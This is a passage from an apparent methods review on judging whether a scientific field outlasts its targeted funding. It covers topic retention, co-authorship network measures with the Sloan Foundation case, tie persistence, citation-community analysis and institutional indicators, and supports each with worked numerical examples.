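The American and Swedish results conflict less than they seem to. Mancuso and Broström also found that both grantees and other applicants moved towards the call's topic relative to people who had not applied. If few of the American controls had sought the same money, Popp and colleagues may have measured a similar mix of the effects of the grant, writing a proposal and already intending to work on the topic. That would not explain why ARPA-E had the largest effect, though, unless its applicants were also unusually ready to change topics.

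### Why the results differ

Programme design probably explains much of the variation. ARPA-E's programme directors have unusual freedom in choosing projects, and Goldstein and Kearney found that they tend to fund proposals that expert reviewers disagree about or call creative. An outsider with an odd idea has a better chance there than with a panel that ranks people by their record in the subject. The British priorities were often broad, such as combating resistance to antibiotics, and Madsen and Nielsen point out that broad priorities make it easier for researchers to fit in work they already do. It would help if evaluators rated how targeted each programme is instead of sorting programmes into targeted and open. Ramos-Vielba and Thomas propose four dimensions for doing so in *Exploring societal targeting in public research funding*.

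In the British data, using narrower topics hardly changed the gap in retention between thematic and responsive grants. When Madsen and Nielsen replaced their 868 topics with 3,972 narrower ones, the similarity between papers from before and during a thematic grant fell from 0.57 to 0.50, because researchers crossed more boundaries. For responsive grants it fell from 0.66 to 0.58. Since the measured level of retention depends on how broad the topics are, an evaluator should trust the comparison between groups more than the level. Resolution may still matter for a small field, because if a map groups the field with its neighbours in one large topic, a researcher can leave the field without changing topic.

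The studies also followed researchers for different lengths of time. The Swedish study's window ends five years after the call. The foundation took months to make its awards and the grants ran for several years, so the winners still had their money for much of that time. The study therefore provides a good deal of evidence about whether grants attract people to a topic, but little about whether they stay. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) cites Mancuso and Broström among studies in which targeted funding caused temporary shifts, but Mancuso and Broström's estimates level off from the third year and show no return to earlier topics. Myers's results do show a return, and they suggest that an evaluator should look again at least five years after the grants end.

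These studies all follow individual grants, not the closure of a whole programme. A British engineer whose thematic grant had expired could often apply for another, and colleagues might still have theirs. When a programme closes, everyone loses that support at once. The drift back to earlier topics could easily be larger after a closure than these studies found. However, some researchers would have invested more in a topic supported by a programme for fifteen years than in one supported by a single grant, which could make them more likely to stay.

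### Newcomers

The main objection to using topic retention as a measure is that a field can survive even if nearly all its first grantees leave. Suppose a programme funds 100 researchers in each of two fields. Ten years after the money ends, 20 of them remain in the first field, but 90 newcomers have joined, so it has 110 people. In the second field, 70 remain and 10 have joined, which makes 80. The second field has higher retention, at 70 percent compared with 20 percent, but it will shrink as its members retire, while the first is replacing the people it loses.

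The objection is right, so low retention alone is never enough to declare a field dead. The existing Swedish, British and Norwegian–Swiss studies are also weak on this point because they all followed the lead researchers on grants. Mancuso and Broström themselves call for research on the more junior members of each team. Doctoral theses are one way to find newcomers. *How Does Government Funding Fuel Scientists* (2025) uses American dissertations on energy technology from 1980 to 2020 to test whether Department of Energy funding increases the supply of new scientists, which many economic models treat as fixed.

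Retention is still worth measuring, mainly because newcomers need supervisors. In a young field, the grantees may be the only people who can supervise a thesis on the topic, so if most of them leave within five years, new students will have few places to train. The same loss does much less harm in an older field with many supervisors. The evaluator should therefore look separately at the grantees who supervise students and give their departures more weight.

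An evaluator can also check whether the programme created the field or only funded it. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* cites the sociologist Gläser, who concluded that the most effective way to promote a topic is to fund people who already work on it. Retention under such a policy will look excellent because the grantees would have stayed anyway. If 60 of 100 grantees still work on the topic five years after the programme ends, but 55 of those did so before it began, the programme drew at most five of the 60 to the topic. It may have drawn more people from among the grantees' students, whose papers the evaluator can score in the same way.

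## Whether the co-authorship network holds together

Topic retention describes individual researchers, but a field's members could all stay with the topic and still stop working together. Co-authored papers are the easiest evidence of collaboration to collect, but they miss informal advice and abandoned projects, and they are of little use in disciplines where most people write alone.

### Building and describing the network

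In a co-authorship network, each author is a node, and a link joins any two authors who have published together. A paper with *k* authors creates *k*(*k* − 1)/2 links, so a paper with three authors creates three links and a paper with ten creates 45. Most analysts count each linked pair once, however many papers the two have written together.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe write a paper together, Chloe writes another with Dev, and Eve writes one with Femi. The network has six authors (*N*) and five links (*E*).

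| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Giant component share | Authors in the largest connected group ÷ all authors | 4/6 = 67% |
| Density | 2*E* / *N*(*N* − 1) | 10/30 = 33% |
| Transitivity | Closed two-link paths ÷ all two-link paths | 3/5 = 60% |
| Mean distance | Total of the shortest distances between pairs in the giant component ÷ number of those pairs | 8/6 = 1.33 |

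The giant component is the largest set of authors who can all reach one another through chains of co-authorship, in this case Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev. Density is the share of possible links that exist. Transitivity measures how often two co-authors of the same person have also written with each other. Ana and Ben have both written with Chloe and with each other, so their path through Chloe is closed. Ana and Dev have both written with Chloe but never together, so their path through her is open. Mean distance is the average number of links between two members of the giant component.

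These measures have no natural threshold for success. *Who is the best connected scientist?* reports that the giant component contains 80 to 90 percent of authors in most of the large databases it covers. The share is lower for high-energy theory and computer science, perhaps because the databases cover those subjects poorly. *Two Decades of Network Science as seen through the co-authorship network* (2019) reports 62.8 percent for network science.

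### The giant component as the sign of a new field

Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009), in *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, argued that a field forms when a giant component appears, meaning that most of its co-authors are linked in one connected group. They traced eight subjects from their beginnings, including string theory, carbon nanotubes, quantum computing and prions, the misfolded proteins behind "mad cow" disease. Each successful subject began as small, separate groups that at some point joined up, and the largest component went from a small fraction of the network to most of it. Only cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can take place near room temperature, never made this transition, despite hundreds of papers.

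*The dynamics of scientific discovery* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2008) gives the details of the same analysis. As a subject grows, its number of co-authorship links, *E*, increases with its number of authors, *N*, as *E* = *A* × *N*<sup>α</sup>, with *A* and α constant for each subject. If α is greater than 1, the average author gains co-authors as the subject grows, and the groups merge once that average passes a threshold. The exponent was 1.38 for cosmological inflation, 1.17 for carbon nanotubes and 0.99 for cold fusion. Density still fell in every subject, because the number of possible links grows with the square of *N* and α was always below 2.

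Bettencourt and Kaiser suggest that postdocs make many of the links between research groups, since they move to a new institution every few years and publish at each. If so, a funder that pays for postdocs is supporting those links as well as research, and the links are at risk when the money stops. In Tham's data on lapsed grants, laboratories lost junior staff for longer than other staff.

Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015) later extended the analysis to nine subjects, including nanotechnology, in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*. They put nanotechnology's transition at about 1,460 authors; by 2010 the field had 333,990. Prion research went through the transition at 61 authors and sustainability science at 6,285. Bettencourt and Kaiser suggest that policymakers could use the transition to recognize when a topic has become a full-fledged field.

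According to the 2008 report, a giant component is probably necessary but not sufficient for a field, because much larger collections that are not single fields, such as all the patents registered in the United States, can go through similar transitions. The evidence for a general law is also limited to eight or nine hand-picked subjects, only one of which failed.

Citron and Way (2018) ran a larger test in *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*. They took 189,000 condensed matter physics papers posted to the preprint repository arXiv between 1992 and 2015, and used software to sort them into 50 topics by the words in their titles and abstracts, without any information about who wrote them. Of the 50 topics' co-authorship networks, 22 developed a dense giant component. Another 17 formed a single large component that stayed "treelike", with thin chains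 of collaboration joining its groups. Nine showed little or no sign of a giant component. Papers picked at random from the same collection behaved quite differently from the topics, so the merging was not just a result of adding more papers.

Fewer than half the topics therefore made the full transition. Some of the shortfall came from missing data. When Citron and Way repeated the analysis with 660,000 papers from the Web of Science, ten experimental topics that arXiv covers poorly also formed large giant components. They also point out that a topic without a dense component may still be well established, because research groups in some subjects seldom publish with one another. So the lack of a giant component is weak evidence that a field has failed, unless the field used to have one.

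The difference between treelike and dense networks probably matters more when funding ends than when a field forms. If a single postdoc's papers are the only connection between two halves of a treelike network, the network splits once those papers drop out of the count. A dense network can lose many people before it breaks up because it has many alternative routes. An evaluator who finds a treelike network late in a programme has reason to expect it to split after the funding ends.

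### The Sloan Foundation's test case

In 2004 the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, an American philanthropy, set out to create a field called the microbiology of the built environment, the study of microbes in places such as homes, vehicles and water systems. It wanted microbiologists and building scientists, who had little to do with each other, to work together. The programme lasted 15 years and awarded $51 million in grants ranging from $3,500 to $2.5 million, with a median of $125,000.

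Hicks, Coil and colleagues (2019), in *Network analysis to evaluate the impact of research funding*, asked whether the programme's funding had produced a community. They identified 307 papers the programme had funded, and counted as funded researchers everyone who had written at least two of them, or one if they had also published heavily in the same journals. This gave them 438 author records in Scopus, a commercial index of research papers.

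They built the comparison group from 97 of the journals in which the funded papers had appeared, picking the 1,000 most prolific authors who had not written any of those papers. They had judged keyword search results too unreliable, and a citation search returned about a million papers. After they matched the names to Scopus records and dropped people with no co-authors in the group, 698 remained. They then collected up to 200 papers per author published since 1999, 85,306 in all, and built a network for each group in each year.

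| Measure | Funded researchers | Comparison authors |
|---|---|---|
| Author records | 438 | 698 |
| Separate components by the end | Fewer than 5 | 15–20 |
| Giant component share by the end | Close to 100% | Close to 100% |
| Density | About 10% from 2012 | Below 2.5% throughout |
| Transitivity | Peak near 90% in 2012, then somewhat lower | Above 60% in 2008–2009, about 50% by 2018 |

Active research awards peaked in 2014 and funded papers in 2016, so Hicks and colleagues estimated a publication lag of two to three years. Allowing for this lag, they concluded that the community had come together in about 2008–2010 and that the programme had achieved its aim of increasing collaboration.

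They also checked whether errors in the data could have produced the result. For each year they generated 100 altered networks by moving 5 percent of the links at random, and most of the differences between the groups remained. They repeated the analysis with only authors who had at least 50 papers, in case the funded group looked better connected because it included more students and postdocs. Little changed, except that the funded group became denser.

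The giant component, which is central to Bettencourt and colleagues' theory, did not distinguish the two groups. Nearly everyone in the comparison group also belonged to one, although nobody had tried to build a field from them, and mean distance differed only slightly between the groups. The case for the programme therefore depends mainly on density and transitivity, and both need more careful treatment than Hicks and colleagues gave them.

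They preferred density because it adjusts for network size, but it does so only in part. If people in two groups have the same number of co-authors on average, the smaller group has the higher density. A group of 438 would then be about 1.6 times as dense as a group of 698. The observed gap was at least fourfold, so size cannot explain all of it, but the real difference in collaboration is smaller than the densities suggest.

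Hicks and colleagues took transitivity near 90 percent to mean that almost everyone in the funded group was working directly with almost everyone else. A density of 10 percent contradicts this, because the average researcher had published with only one in ten of the others. Ten isolated laboratories of ten people would have a transitivity of 100 percent and a density of 9 percent if everyone had published with all the others in their own laboratory. The small number of separate components is better evidence that the funded groups had joined up.

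The comparison group also favours the programme. People selected for writing some of the same 307 papers are almost bound to be better connected than people selected for publishing often in the same 97 journals. The comparison group included some neuroscientists and writers of news stories. A fairer group would have been the people who wrote a set of a few hundred papers on a neighbouring topic that had no programme.

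The timing also makes it harder to credit the growth in funding with bringing these researchers together. The number of new research awards grew quickly only from 2011, and with a lag of two to three years most of the resulting papers would have appeared from 2013 onwards. By then transitivity had already peaked and density had levelled off. Perhaps the modest early grants accounted for most of the effect, or perhaps these researchers were starting to collaborate anyway.

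Two of the study's four authors, David Coil and Jonathan Eisen, had Sloan Foundation funding. They declared it, stated that the funders had no part in the design or analysis, and published their code and list of papers. Still, an evaluation by people outside the programme would carry more weight.

### Why the Sloan study cannot show survival

Even if the programme created the community, the study cannot show whether the community outlasted it, because the networks are cumulative. Hicks and colleagues linked two authors in the 2011 network if they had published together at any time between 1999 and 2011. A pair who wrote one paper together in 2003 and never published together again are still linked in 2018. If all 438 authors had stopped publishing at the end of 2014, the 2018 network would have had the same density, transitivity and giant component as the 2014 network.

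They used cumulative networks because the data for 2018 were incomplete and the programme was winding down, which made the latest years noisy. That is sensible for studying formation, but a study of survival depends on those years. They also drew the network in separate time slices, without carrying old links forward. The last slice covers 2015–2018, the peak years for funded papers. They warn against reading much into the pictures because a network's appearance depends on the drawing method.

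The data also stop too soon. The programme ran until roughly 2018, so with a lag of two to three years its closure should start to affect papers in about 2021. The code is public, so an evaluator with access to Scopus could extend the series well past that date, but would have to change how the code treats old links.

### Letting old links expire

The simplest fix is a sliding window. The network for 2020 might include only links from papers published from 2018 to 2020, and the network for 2021 would drop 2018. *The Emergence of Higher-Order Structure in Scientific and Technological Knowledge Networks* (2020) uses a three-year window for collaborations on papers and patents. *On time-varying collaboration networks* (2013) suggests a more gradual method, in which a link loses weight as it ages.

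Suppose researchers in a field form 100 new co-authorship links a year during a ten-year programme and 20 a year afterwards, and no pair publishes together twice. The cumulative network has 1,000 links when the money ends and 1,100 five years later, so it seems to be growing slowly. A network that includes only the previous three years of papers shrinks from 300 links to 60 over the same period.

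In the co-authorship networks for their physics topics, Citron and Way removed a link if the pair had not published together again within two, five or ten years. For quantum computing and magnetic materials, the giant component hardly changed with limits of five or ten years, because enough pairs kept publishing together. In another topic it formed much more slowly, and with limits of two or five years it began to break up. In research on transport measurements, which concerns how materials conduct heat and electricity, no large component formed under any of the limits. Citron and Way conclude that the patterns reported in earlier studies depend heavily on the assumption that links are permanent.

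A time window that is too short makes a healthy network look fragmented, since two people who publish together every five years appear unconnected in most two-year windows. A window that is too long hides decline. Three and five years are reasonable choices, and it is best to report both.

Density can rise as a co-authorship network shrinks. A field with 400 authors and 2,400 links has a density of 3 percent. If it falls to 20 close colleagues with 60 links, its density is 32 percent. The giant component's share may also rise to 100 percent, because everyone left belongs to the same group. A small, tight remnant can therefore score higher on both measures than the field did at its height, so the number of active authors should always appear alongside both.

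With windows, an evaluator can also test a field before its funding ends, by rebuilding the current network without the papers that acknowledge the funder and checking whether the giant component survives. Hicks and colleagues describe a related approach in a study of Slovenian science, which removed funded lead researchers from the giant component and counted the remaining pieces. Removing them exaggerates the danger somewhat, because some would find other money and keep working together.

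### Tie persistence

Network measures taken over a sliding window can stay steady while the people in the network change completely. To find out whether the collaborations a programme created have lasted, the evaluator has to follow individual pairs of co-authors. Tie persistence is the share of pairs from one period that publish together again in a later one.

Most collaborations are short, even when nobody's funding has ended. Petersen (2015), in *Quantifying the impact of weak, strong, and super ties in scientific careers*, followed 473 physicists and cell biologists through more than 166,000 collaborations. Between 60 and 80 percent of these lasted no more than a year. Those that produced at least two papers lasted four to six years on average, about as long as a doctorate or a postdoctoral post, and only about 1 percent of them lasted more than 15 to 20 years. Low persistence after a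 programme ends is therefore normal, and a persistence rate means little without a comparison group.

In *Ties That Last*, Dahlander and McFarland (2013) studied collaborations at Stanford University from 1993 to 2007, and counted a pair as at risk of collaborating only while both people were at the university. An evaluator can adapt this method by counting a pair as at risk only while both authors are still publishing. Otherwise a death or a move into industry would look like the end of a collaboration.

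Suppose 200 pairs published together in the last three years of a programme. In 80 of those pairs, at least one member has stopped publishing by the later period, which leaves 120 pairs that could still publish together. Of these, 50 do, so tie persistence is 42 percent. The comparison group starts with 250 pairs, of which 200 could still publish together and 60 do, or 30 percent. The programme's collaborations seem to have lasted better.

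The comparison changes if the evaluator includes the pairs who dropped out. The programme lost 40 percent of its pairs because at least one member stopped publishing, and the comparison group lost 20 percent. Of all the original pairs, 25 percent in the programme repeated their collaboration, against 24 percent in the comparison group, so the programme's advantage almost disappears. Its researchers were more likely to leave, but those who stayed were more likely to keep working together. An evaluator needs the repeat rates both with and without the dropouts to see this.

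The 12-point gap is also less certain than it looks. Treating pairs as independent gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 23 points, but the true interval is wider and may well include zero, because pairs from the same laboratory are not independent. Ten people who always publish together make up 45 pairs, so one laboratory's decision to continue could account for most of the 50 repeats. Resampling whole laboratories instead of single pairs gives a more accurate interval.

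Dahlander and McFarland estimate the chance that a pair will publish together again in each year, given that it has not already done so. If 30 of the 120 pairs do so in the first year, 12 of the remaining 90 in the second and 8 of the remaining 78 in the third, the yearly chances are 25, 13 and 10 percent. A decline like this would suggest that many of the early repeats came from leftover grant papers. The evaluator should exclude these papers, as when measuring topic retention.

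A pair can also keep publishing together but leave the field. If only 20 of the 50 repeating pairs publish on the programme's topic, persistence within the field is 17 percent. The other 30 pairs now publish together on other topics, which may be a sign of absorption, particularly if they apply the programme's methods to a neighbouring subject.

The comparison pairs should resemble the programme's pairs in everything except funding that affects persistence. *Interpretable Link Prediction in AI-Driven Cancer Research* (2025) found that pairs were more likely to publish together again if they had many co-authors in common or worked in similar disciplines, and less likely if they had been publishing for a long time. Sloan's programme paired microbiologists with building scientists, so its pairs would probably have been less likely to keep publishing together than those in a single-discipline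 programme, even if the funding had continued. They should therefore be compared with other cross-disciplinary pairs who had no targeted funding.

Dahlander and McFarland found that strangers begin to collaborate when they see desirable or matching traits in each other, while existing partners continue when they value the relationship and what they have done together. They infer that the activities that create ties differ from those that sustain them. A funder who pays mainly for workshops may therefore create many ties that soon lapse. However, a field can lose most of its old ties and still survive if newcomers form new ones, so the evaluator should also count ties that involve at least one person who entered after the funding ended.

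### Large teams, wrong names and students

Papers with many authors distort all these measures. A consortium paper with 30 authors creates 435 links, many between people who have hardly met. All of these links count as broken if the consortium never publishes again, or as lasting if it publishes an annual update.

Such papers also inflate transitivity, because any three people who sign the same paper form a closed triangle. Kim and Diesner (2017), in *Over-time measurement of triadic closure in coauthorship networks*, counted a triangle only if two people published together after each had already worked with the same third person. Earlier studies had put the rate at which this happens at 20 to 40 percent, but in four large sets of papers, Kim and Diesner found 1 to 3 percent on their lower estimate and 4 to 7 percent on their upper one. Much of a research community's apparent closeness may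 therefore come from papers with three or more authors, which is another reason not to rely on the 90 percent in the Sloan study.

They also left out the papers with the most authors, setting the cut-off at 7 authors for computer science and 14 for physics and biomedicine, which kept 98 to 99 percent of papers. Another remedy is to weight links, so that a link from a paper by two people counts for more than a link from a paper by thirty.

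Errors in names can merge two people or split one. If two researchers called J. Smith become one node, that node may connect groups that have never worked together and enlarge the giant component. If one researcher appears under two names, some of that person's ties seem to break. Bettencourt and Kaiser identified researchers by first initial and surname, which tends to merge people. Citron and Way used full names, which tends to split them, and checked that initials gave similar results.

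Splitting one author into two is the worse error in a study of survival, because it looks like decline. The method that Kim and Diesner used for their physics data wrongly split 12 percent of a sample of authors. At that rate, about 23 percent of pairs would include at least one split author. The Sloan study's 438 funded records contain only 393 distinct names, so some researchers probably appear in it twice. If the error rate is the same in the comparison group, the gap between the groups is more reliable than either group's figure alone. The rates may differ, though, because names are harder to tell apart in some countries than in others, and the groups may differ in where their members come from.

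Ties between supervisors and students should be measured separately, since most of them end when the student graduates, whatever happens to the field. Suppose that 70 of the 120 pairs in the example are a supervisor and a student, and 20 of those pairs repeat. The other 50 are pairs of established researchers, and 30 of those repeat. Persistence is then 29 percent for supervisors and students and 60 percent for established researchers. A programme that spent heavily on studentships would therefore have lower overall persistence than one that funded professors to work together.

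A former student may stop publishing with a supervisor because the student now runs a laboratory on the same topic, which is a good outcome for the field. Thesis records, or a large gap between the years in which two authors first published, can identify most student-supervisor pairs. The evaluator should then check whether the student still publishes in the field and has found other co-authors there.

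## Whether the field's papers still cite one another

Reference lists are evidence that researchers build on one another's work, even if they never write a paper together. A citation community is a set of papers that cite one another much more than their numbers would predict. If a field's papers still form such a community ten years after its funding programme closed, its members are probably still reading one another's work. If the papers mostly cite other fields, the field may have dissolved, or its work may have moved into neighbouring fields.

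### Finding the communities

The evaluator first links the papers. Direct citation links a paper to every paper in its reference list. Bibliographic coupling links two papers that share references, and co-citation links two papers that appear together in later reference lists. Bibliographic coupling works best for the most recent years, because a new paper has all its references on the day it appears but may not be cited for years.

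Software then sorts the linked papers into groups. A common choice is the Leiden algorithm, introduced by Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*. One version gives each possible grouping a score:

Q = Σ [e<sub>c</sub> − γ n<sub>c</sub>(n<sub>c</sub> − 1)/2]

Here e<sub>c</sub> is the number of links inside community *c*, n<sub>c</sub> is its number of papers, and γ is the resolution, which the evaluator sets. The algorithm starts with every paper in its own community and moves papers one at a time when doing so raises the score. It then checks whether any community should be broken up, treats each resulting group as a single item, and repeats the process until nothing improves. The older Louvain algorithm lacks this check. In tests by Traag and colleagues, up to 25 percent of Louvain's communities were badly connected, and up to 16 percent contained papers linked to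 the rest only through papers outside the community.

Merging two groups raises the score only if the density of links between them, meaning the share of possible links that exist, is greater than the resolution γ. Two groups of 100 papers each have 10,000 possible links between them. If 200 of these exist, the density is 2 percent, so the algorithm merges the groups when γ is 0.01 and keeps them apart when γ is 0.05. A small field can therefore gain or lose its own community just because the evaluator changed γ.

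### Matching communities across periods

To follow a field over time, the evaluator repeats the clustering for each period and matches communities across periods by the papers they share. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of papers in both communities divided by the number in either. The periods have to overlap, because each paper has only one publication date and separate periods would share no papers. If a field publishes 100 papers a year, two five-year periods that start two years apart have 300 papers in common out of 700. The index is then 0.43 even if the field hasn't changed, so a threshold of 0.5 would wrongly classify it as dead.

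In *Exploring and comparing temporal clustering methods*, Cambe, Grauwin and colleagues (2020) avoid overlapping periods by counting the references shared by papers from different periods. They match each community to the closest one in the periods before and after. A community has split if it is the closest predecessor of two later communities, and two communities have merged if they have the same closest successor.

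The Jaccard index can make a field that was absorbed into a larger one look as if it died. Suppose all 200 of a field's papers in the shared years end up in a chemistry community of 5,000. The index is 200 divided by 5,000, or 0.04, which is below any sensible threshold for a match. *Cross-Community Dynamics in Science* (2010) also measures overlap relative to the earlier or the later community alone. Relative to the earlier one, the overlap is 100 percent, which correctly indicates a merger.

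Small communities can also drop out for a year or two because a few papers fell on the other side of a boundary. *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks* (2024) allows for such gaps by comparing a community's last known form with later periods.

### The within-field citation ratio

The software can still find a community even as a field's papers cite one another less each year, so the evaluator also needs to measure how strong the community is. The within-field citation ratio does this by dividing the share of a field's references that go to its own papers by the field's share of all the papers its authors could have cited.

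Suppose a field accounts for 1 percent of all papers, and 30 percent of its references are to its own papers. Authors who picked references at random would cite the field 1 percent of the time, so the ratio of actual to expected citations is 30. If the field still accounts for 1 percent of papers ten years later but only 12 percent of its references are to its own papers, the ratio is 12.

A ratio of 12 is misleadingly high because researchers don't pick references at random from all of science. Suppose the field produces 10 percent of chemistry papers and sends 90 percent of its references to chemistry. A random tenth of chemistry papers would then receive 9 percent of the field's references. Measured against that baseline, the ratio falls over time from 3.3 to 1.3, and the community has almost disappeared. The evaluator should calculate the ratio against both baselines.

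The ratio can also rise while a field declines. If the field's share of all papers falls from 1 percent to 0.25 percent and the share of its references that go to its own papers falls from 30 percent to 10 percent, the ratio rises from 30 to 40. It should therefore appear alongside the two shares. Self-citations are also worth excluding, since a few laboratories citing their own papers can keep the ratio high.

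*Multiplex coupling* (2026) uses a similar ratio to compare traditions in management research, measuring how much each pair overlaps in references and in topics relative to chance. Of 78 pairs, nine grew apart in their references while their topics stayed the same. Papers that share a funder's topic but few references may likewise come from separate groups using the same label.

### Recent papers and outside readers

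The ratio may hold steady only because authors keep citing the field's founding papers long after they have stopped reading anything new in it. To check, the evaluator can recalculate the ratio using only references to papers from the previous five years. Suppose that during the programme the field produced 1 percent of recent papers, and 25 percent of its references to recent work went to its own papers, a ratio of 25. Ten years after the programme, the figures are 0.5 percent and 4 percent, a ratio of 8. The ratio adjusts for the field's smaller share of recent papers, so the drop reflects more than a shortage of new papers to cite.

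The age of a field's references also needs a comparison group, because the field may stop citing its classics at the same rate as its whole discipline. *Citation Amnesia* (2025), which covers about 240 million papers, reports that many fields now cite older work markedly less than they used to, with the sharpest drop in natural language processing.

The evaluator should also check whether citations from outside the field are rising. Suppose a field's papers receive 1,000 citations a year during the programme, 300 of them from outside, and 1,200 a year a decade later, 900 of them from outside. If the within-field ratio has fallen over the same years, other fields have probably absorbed the work. If outside citations had fallen too, researchers would probably be abandoning it. Citations to papers published after the funding ended are the best evidence, because a famous early paper can attract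 outside citations for decades. As with paper counts, the evaluator should adjust for the size of the database, here by dividing each year's citations by the total number of references in the database that year.

### How fields usually rise and fall

Fields also decline when no funder has left, so an evaluator needs to know what an ordinary decline looks like. Singh, Barme and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, examined 1.45 million papers posted to arXiv up to 2018. They defined 175 fields by the subject tags that authors chose, and measured each field's size as its share of that year's papers. For 66 of the 72 fields they analysed, a single type of curve fitted the rise and fall:

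G(t) = (1/β) exp(−z − e<sup>−z</sup>), where z = (t − α)/β

Here *t* is the time since the field's first paper, α is when the field peaks, and β sets the width of the curve. The curve rises faster than it falls. If β is five years, a field has about 1 percent of its peak share ten years before the peak and 32 percent ten years after.

That decline is less serious than it looks. The number of papers on arXiv doubled every six years, so it roughly tripled in ten. A field whose share fell to 32 percent of its peak over those ten years would still publish about as many papers as at its peak, and could easily be self-sustaining. An evaluator who sees a field's share fall after a programme closes should compare the fall with a curve like this before attributing it to the loss of funding.

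The curve may not describe every field, however, because Singh and colleagues kept only fields with at least ten years of activity and a single peak at least three years from either end of the data. These criteria excluded most of the 175 fields, including those that had revived or were still growing. The remaining fields all declined, as expected of fields chosen because they had already peaked.

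Chavalarias and Cointet (2013), in *Phylomemetic Patterns in Science Evolution*, tracked how topics branch, merge and disappear. They took about 200,000 papers on embryos, grouped the terms that often appeared together each year, and matched the groups from year to year, allowing a group to descend from several earlier ones. They measured a group's density by how strongly its terms were linked. Groups that lasted had up to twice the average density, and low-density groups were up to 40 percent more likely to be in decline than high-density ones. The results were similar for a second set of papers, on networks in biology.

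Density also fell just before groups branched or merged, and then recovered. A field that loses coherence three years after a programme ends could therefore be about to either disappear or reorganise, and the evaluator may have to wait several more years to find out which. These groups consist of terms, not citations, so citation communities may not behave the same way.

The most useful recent study for this purpose is Kang, Danziger and colleagues' *Limited diffusion of scientific knowledge forecasts collapse* (2025). They built 28,504 biomedical subfields around papers by elite scientists, covering nearly 1.9 million papers, and measured how far beyond its authors' circle of collaborators each subfield was cited. They defined a collapse as an extreme drop in citations over two years, compared with the subfield's own history, and 4,480 subfields had one. By the age of 20 years, an estimated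 22.5 percent of the subfields cited from closest to that circle had collapsed, compared with 9.1 percent of those cited from furthest away.

High internal citation is ambiguous. It defines a citation community, but a community that hardly anyone else cites is more likely to collapse. A field probably has the best prospects if its within-field ratio holds steady while outside citations grow.

A field may survive a collapse in citations. Papers in more than 80 percent of the collapsed subfields acknowledged new grants after the collapse. The number of new grants had peaked about seven years earlier, which Kang and colleagues present mainly as evidence that funders are slow to react. But their main model controls only for size, growth and past citations, so the loss of funding may have caused some of the collapses.

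Smaller studies provide less direct evidence. *What drives the growth of black holes* (2025), a review of a decade of astronomy, followed 13 citation communities from 2003 to 2023. It warns that sudden surges in publication are unlikely to last, and suggests that researchers may have moved to growing topics because more money was available. *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas* (2026) measured modularity, or how sharply a network divides into separate communities, among the works cited in three research areas, including superstring theory. Modularity fell as each area emerged, perhaps because separate bodies of knowledge were joining up. An evaluator could check whether modularity rises after a programme closes. In the Sloan Foundation's case, a rise would suggest that microbiologists and building scientists were returning to separate literatures.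 But the study covers only three areas, and only as they emerged.

### Testing the method

The clustering algorithm's resolution setting has a large effect on the results. In *Well-Connected Communities in Real-World and Synthetic Networks*, Park, Tabatabaee and colleagues (2023) applied the Leiden algorithm to 75 million papers at five resolution settings. The share that fell in a community of at least 11 papers ranged from 6 to 99 percent. When they scored groupings by modularity instead, 98.7 percent of the communities could each be split by removing one citation link. They then broke up weak communities until all the remaining ones were well connected. At most 68.7 percent of papers still belonged to one, so perhaps a third or more have no real community.

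An active field may also lack a community of its own. Held and Velden (2019), in *How to interpret algorithmically constructed topical structures of research specialties?*, studied invasion biology, which deals with species that spread outside their native range. Clustering about 25,700 of its papers gave 6 communities at one setting and 16, mostly subdivisions of the 6, at another. But when they located the same papers on a map of all science with 4,047 small fields, only one of these, on invasive plants, consisted mostly of invasion biology. About two-thirds of the papers were scattered over hundreds of other fields, making up less than 10 percent of each. An evaluator using that map might have concluded that invasion biology had dissolved. The within-field ratio avoids this problem because it can use papers found by keyword, whether or not they form a community.

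But the ratio then misses work that continues under another name, as keyword searches usually do. *BackTrend* (2026) describes a topic that seemed to collapse in 2024 in a collection limited to convolutional neural networks, an established design for image-recognition software. Researchers had moved the techniques to the transformer, a newer design that the collection didn't cover.

Changing the database can be just as misleading. Suppose a field's papers contain 1,000 references, 300 of them to the field, and the evaluator switches to a database that lacks half of the field's cited papers. Only 850 references now match, 150 of them within the field, so the within-field share falls from 30 to 18 percent. If the field's share of the database falls from 1 to 0.5 percent, the ratio of the within-field share to the database share rises from 30 to 35. When the within-field share and the ratio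 suddenly move in opposite directions, it suggests a change in the data rather than in the field.

The clustering software can also give different answers for the same data. Cambe and colleagues ran the Louvain algorithm 100 times for each period and chose the results that fitted together best. They tested this method on 6,582 papers by leading figures in the study of wavelets, a mathematical tool for analysing signals, and compared the result with a history written by an expert on their team. Agreement was about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, against roughly 0.65 when they clustered all the years at once. They acknowledge that the history was one person's judgement, but few evaluations of a funded field have even one expert history for comparison.

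When a community disappears, the evaluator should find the later papers that cite its last papers and read a sample of them. If they only mention the field's results, its work has become background knowledge. If they extend its methods under another name, the field has been absorbed. *Drift Inspector* (2026) separates topics that papers only discuss from topics to which they claim to contribute. The share of papers claiming a contribution to syntactic parsing, the analysis of sentence structure by computer, fell from about 5 percent in 2020 to almost nothing in 2025, and the few remaining claims had scattered among neighbouring topics.

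## Whether journals, degree programmes and research centres survive

In Mullins's model, a group becomes a specialty when institutions take over its training and recruitment. Citation data cannot show whether that has happened, so an evaluator also has to look at the institutions. These have different sources of funding, so the end of a targeted programme affects some sooner than others. The delays in the table are rough estimates.

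| Institution | What to count | Where the data are | Who pays | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journals | Foundings, closures, submissions, changes of scope | Register of serial numbers (ISSN), publishers' websites, editors' reports | Libraries, authors, learned societies | One to three years for submissions, a decade or more for closure |
| Conferences | Paying participants, submitted abstracts | Printed programmes, organisers' accounts | Participants, sponsors, often the funder | One or two years |
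| Degree programmes | New students, degrees, openings, closures | National statistics, accreditation lists | Students and governments | Four years or more |
| University posts | Posts on the university's own budget, replacements | Staff lists, job advertisements | Universities | Until the holder leaves |
| Research centres | Income by source, staff, research topics | Annual reports, surveys of directors | Universities, companies, other funders | Immediate for income, often a decade for closure |

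### Journals and conferences

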